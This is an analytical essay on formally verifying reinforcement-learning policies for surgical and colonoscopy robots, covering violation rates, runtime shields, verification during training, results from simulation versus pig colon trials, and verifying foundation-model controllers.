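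Sequences of actions are harder to check, because each rule covers only one image and one decision. A policy could keep alternating between left and right turns while the capsule advanced into the wall ahead, and each decision could still be permissible. In his thesis, Corsi calls the restriction to single decisions a substantial limitation for robots, whose safety depends on how their actions add up over time, and he develops rules that cover several steps. Checking such rules requires a model of how each action changes the next image, which in a colon depends on how the tissue bends and moves.

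Finally, all four rules use brightness to measure distance. Corsi and colleagues criticise older controllers for steering towards the darkest region, which they say can be an unreliable target because of lighting, focal length and the shape of the surrounding tissue. The same objection applies to their rules. A nearby wall in shadow might not reach 0.8, and a wet patch farther away might reflect enough light to exceed it. Corsi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and do not report how far the camera is from the wall when a square reaches 0.8.

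## The argument that surgical robots need verified policies

Corsi and colleagues argue that surgical robots need verified policies because a policy that does well in trials may still act dangerously on rare inputs, which is unacceptable in surgery. They argue that training cannot rule out such actions but formal verification can. The evidence for the claim about trials is strong. The claim about verification needs the most qualification, because a proof covers only the rules someone has written down and the inputs the network receives.

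### Rare failures in policies that pass trials

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated surgical arm to grasp the fat over a kidney and lift it to expose a tumour. They defined a safe workspace with eleven limits on the arm's position, five for the approach and six for the lift. They trained one policy with a one-point penalty whenever the arm left the workspace or touched an organ, and another without the penalty.

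An ordinary verifier answers only yes or no, so a policy that breaks a rule at a single point fails just like one that breaks it everywhere. Pore and colleagues therefore measured the violation rate:

$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{\text{size of the input regions where the policy breaks the rule}}{\text{size of the rule's whole input range}}.$$

Their tool splits the range into smaller and smaller boxes until it can prove that the policy either obeys or breaks the rule throughout each box. It then adds up the boxes with violations. The violation rate, averaged over the eleven limits, was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. The two policies exposed the tumour about equally well.

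The penalised policy fully satisfied nine of the eleven limits, but it violated the limit on the side of the spinal column in 24.4% of that limit's range, a worrying result that the average obscures.

Pore and colleagues then recorded 1,000 runs of the penalised policy and found that it seldom met the inputs on which it would break a limit. Someone who watched all 1,000 runs might therefore have noticed little wrong, which is the danger Corsi has in mind. Violations in such rare states may also matter little. Pore and colleagues answer that small disturbances could push a real robot into those states, with possibly fatal consequences.

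A later experiment makes it harder to dismiss such violations as theoretical. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies to steer a simulated particle around obstacles and examined the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet all failed verification. In a further test without any safeguard, the same policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. A hundred trials were too few to reliably reveal such rare collisions, since even a policy that collides in 3% of its trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without a collision.

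### How much failure surgery can tolerate

Corsi argues in his thesis that a neural network should be certified before it does anything dangerous, just as people need a licence to drive and a degree to operate on patients. He argues that good trial results are not enough. He considers medical robots one of the most important cases because they act directly on a person, who often cannot react to a mistake. Such a robot should protect the patient's health even if that means failing to complete the task.

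The comparison with a driving test supports requiring trials more than it supports requiring proof, because a driving test samples only a short stretch of behaviour and licensed drivers still crash. But there are two reasons to ask more of a network than of a driver. An examiner can usually assume that someone who handles one bend safely will handle a nearly identical one. That assumption can fail for a network, as it did for the colonoscopy policy that steered towards the wall after one square changed by 0.1. A fault in a policy would also recur in every robot that runs it.

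This doesn't mean that a policy must have zero violations to be acceptable. Corsi accepts that a policy with a huge input space is unlikely to be 100% safe, and that meeting a stated tolerance might be enough. Pore and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rules whose violation would do more harm. If breaking the limit near the spine counted ten times as much as breaking any other, the penalised policy's average violation rate would rise from 3.07% to 12.7%.

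A violation rate weighted by how often each input occurs is closer to what matters to the patient, but calculating it requires knowing those frequencies. Pore and colleagues call the unweighted rate an upper bound on the probability of a violation, which is true only if the inputs that cause violations occur no more often than their share of the input range. An arm that spent most of its time in the part of the workspace that produces those inputs could have a violation probability far above 24.4%.

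A rate of zero avoids this problem because it stays zero no matter how often each input occurs or how one weighs the harm. Zero therefore seems the right standard for a few narrow rules against grave errors. It is less obviously right for the colonoscopy rules, because one forbidden action probably turns the tip by about a degree, and it would take many in a row to push the capsule through the wall.

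Regulators do not require zero risk either. The EU's Medical Device Regulation accepts a risk if the benefit to the patient justifies it, and the US Food and Drug Administration considers a device safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. Both expect manufacturers to verify and validate their software through methods such as testing and review, but neither requires a mathematical proof. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires accuracy, robustness and human oversight in high-risk systems, but not formal verification. A manufacturer could submit a proof as evidence, but a proof of four rules about brightness would be a small part of the evidence submitted.

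### What training leaves uncertain

Corsi argues that training can't eliminate all violations. Many researchers hold that a good enough reward can produce any desired behaviour, which would undercut his claim. Corsi accepts this in theory, but he cites experiments in which leading algorithms struggled once the reward had to encode more than three behavioural requirements.

In the retraction study, Pore and colleagues trained one policy with penalties for only three of the eleven limits. It never broke those three, but it broke one of the others on every input to which that limit applied. They suspect that learning to avoid some dangers pushed the arm towards another, though they say this needs more investigation.

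Still, three colonoscopy policies satisfied all four rules, so training can produce a policy without violations. The difficulty is identifying such policies, because the recorded rewards and costs cannot distinguish a policy that has no violations from one whose violations did not occur in training. This claim is weaker than Corsi's, but it is enough for the argument, and better training methods would not overturn it.

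### What a proof covers

A verifier can make that distinction only for the rules it is given, and the four colonoscopy rules don't cover the case where the camera points straight at the colon wall.

A proof also guarantees safety only if the network's inputs are accurate. The retraction policy gets the positions of the tumour and the organs from data collected before the operation. If an organ has moved since then, the arm can stay within every verified limit and still hit it. Colonoscopy navigation has a similar weakness because it uses brightness to judge distance.

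Verification can reject unsafe policies but does not repair them, so it may also leave engineers with no policy to use. Corsi and colleagues analysed hundreds of well-trained policies for their 2024 paper and found none that was safe over the whole input range.

The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than Corsi's. Engineers should check a surgical policy against every rule they can state precisely, in addition to testing it. Whether they should do so by selecting verified networks depends on how well the alternatives work.

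### Human guidance during training

One alternative is to have a person intervene during training. In *Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) let a human take over the simulated endoscope with a keyboard early in training. The agent lost 2.5 points each time the human took over, and it also earned rewards for acting as the human had.

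Tan and colleagues object that the 2023 colonoscopy policy has only a few actions and sees only coarse blocks of the image. They argue that the lack of continuous steering creates safety risks that limit its clinical use. The criticism is partly fair, but the coarse grid made verification feasible. Tan and colleagues' network takes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which amounts to 49,152 input numbers, compared with 16 for the 2023 policy.

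Their own steering is also only partly continuous. The tip can move by any amount up to a limit, but it bends in steps of 5 degrees, compared with about one degree in the 2023 design.

Tan and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated colon not used in training. Their safety score starts at 1 and falls when the endoscope comes within 5 mm of the wall (weight 0.4), collides with it (0.5) or presses on it (0.1). The path error is the average distance from the colon's centre line.

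| Method | Safety score | Path error (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.732 | 14.14 |
| Constrained PPO | 0.783 | 10.70 |
| Human-guided PPO | 0.862 | 8.02 |
| Human experts | 0.885 | 8.03 |

The constrained PPO is their version of the 2023 method. They describe its training but no verification step, so the comparison tests only half of what Corsi and his co-authors proposed. The scores are also averages, so they are weak evidence about rare inputs. Force counts for only a tenth of the weight, and the simulated colon does not deform in real time, so the forces are uncertain. Human guidance seems to be a good way to train a policy, but it cannot replace checking the policy afterwards.

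The more important difference may be what each robot can do when it loses sight of the channel. Tan and colleagues' endoscope stops advancing and, after five seconds, backs out slowly along its own path. The simulated endoscope in Gao, Qian and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning for Follow-the-Leader Robotic Endoscopic Navigation via Synthetic Data* (2026) also moves forward only when it has the channel in view. The 2023 capsule cannot stop or retreat, and verifying its policy cannot make up for the lack of those actions.

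Gao and colleagues support one part of the 2023 design. They found that steering straight at the deepest part of the image often made the robot turn too early and hit the wall in a bend, as Corsi and colleagues had said of older controllers.

### Shields

A shield checks the policy's actions while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. Pore and colleagues had already proposed something similar in 2021, running their verification tool during the operation.

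A shield for the four colonoscopy rules would be almost trivial to write. At most one rule can apply to any image, so a short program could compare the 16 numbers with the thresholds, exclude the forbidden action and take the highest-scoring of the other four. Any of the 600 policies would then obey all four rules, so there would be no need to train thousands of networks and keep only three.

This is a serious objection to the 2023 method, though not to verification in general. Corsi's complaint that such restrictions make agents overcautious doesn't answer it, because he is referring to restrictions during training and this shield would be added afterwards. A better answer is that the verified policy's behaviour has already been observed in simulation, and adding a shield might change it. For example, the robot might alternate between the turn that replaces a forbidden one and a turn back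 towards the wall. Testing the shielded policies in the four colon models would show whether this happens.

Shields take much more computing time when the rules are more complicated. In the particle experiment, Corsi and colleagues gave the shield 1,000 logical formulas to enforce. It prevented every collision, but the computation for each run took 31 to 40 times as long, even though the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

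Their solution combines verification with a shield. Before the robot runs, a verifier finds the input regions in which the policy is provably safe, which took about two hours per policy. The shield then switches on only outside those regions. It was active 29% to 45% of the time, and the computation took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. The safety guarantee still held because the verifier had already proved the policy safe wherever the shield was off. In a second task, with a wheeled robot, they saved time by estimating the safe regions statistically instead of proving them exactly.

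Such a shield needs a model of how each action changes the robot's surroundings. This model is available for a particle in a flat arena but much harder to obtain for soft tissue. Corsi has continued this work, and his home page lists papers from 2025 on shields for continuous spaces and on explaining why no shield can satisfy a given set of rules.

### Verification during training

Hand-written rules are the weak point of both shields and verified policies. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, presents a method meant to reduce the dependence on them. The method also appears in the article *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When the agent reaches an unsafe state during training, the program records a small region around that state as a new rule and merges similar rules.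 It then estimates how much the current policy violates the rules and uses that estimate to guide further training.

Exact verification is too slow to repeat throughout training, so the estimate is probabilistic. The method also learns rules only from dangers the agent meets in training, so it can miss the rarest inputs, which are the reason to verify a policy. For a surgical robot, it would make sense to collect rules this way, have a clinician review them, and then run an exact check on the finished policy.

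### From simulation to real tissue

After the 2023 paper, no one appears to have tested the verified colonoscopy policies on a physical robot. When Marzari restated the work in the thesis, the evidence still came only from the simulator.

*ColoACT* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of what such a test might involve, although it describes a different kind of system, a small robot that drives itself through the colon on soft treads. Its policy learned by imitation from 214 recordings of people steering the robot through excised pig colons. The policy receives the camera image, a depth estimate and a map that emphasises the folds. At each step it predicts the next 16 actions, and the robot averages the overlapping predictions to move smoothly.

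Hu and colleagues tested it in four pig colons that were not used in its training. It succeeded in 85.4% of 48 trials in straight segments and 72.5% of 40 trials in curved ones. It got through 7 of 10 sharp turns, 6 of 10 double bends and 3 of 10 triple bends. The 2023 policies reached the end of all four simulated colons in every trial. The robots are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that success in a simulated colon does not reliably predict success in a real one.

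With the camera image alone, without the depth estimate and the fold map, the success rate fell to 35.4% in straight segments and 25% in curved ones. This result is more troubling for the 2023 design, because its colonoscopy policy receives only 16 brightness values, far less than a full image. Those values may be enough in a simulator with consistent lighting but not enough on wet, irregular tissue.

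None of this would invalidate the proofs. A policy that never chooses "up" for any input in the stated range will not choose it for those inputs, whichever camera supplies them. But the proofs would be of little use if brightness no longer indicated where the wall was, or if the robot could not get round the first bend.

Excised tissue is also easier to navigate than a live patient's colon in some respects, since it does not contract. Hu and colleagues plan to add force sensing and move on to live trials. They report no formal verification. Their network processes full images, so it would be much harder to verify than one with 16 inputs.

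### Foundation models

On his home page, Corsi describes recent work combining reinforcement learning with foundation models, which are even larger networks trained on broad collections of text, images or other data. In June 2025 he joined SAFRON, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, to study the safety of such models when they control robots. He writes that these models "cannot simply be treated as black boxes".

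Corsi's argument that surgical robots need verified policies is difficult to apply to systems built on large language models. In their 2024 shielding paper, Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that it is not clear how to verify these models, yet researchers are already using them to steer endoscopes. The system in *BiliVLA* builds on a language model and takes written instructions along with the camera image. It completed 84.85% of its tasks in a physical model of the bile duct. It was trained to back away from the wall, but there is no proof that it will always do so.

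A shield that checks every action does not depend on a proof about the network, so it could in principle work with a foundation model. The 2024 version, which saves computation by leaving the shield off in some regions, could not, because it needs a verifier to find those regions. Corsi still describes his goal as "robust systems with clear safety guarantees". For a foundation model in a surgical robot, those guarantees would for now have to come from outside the network.
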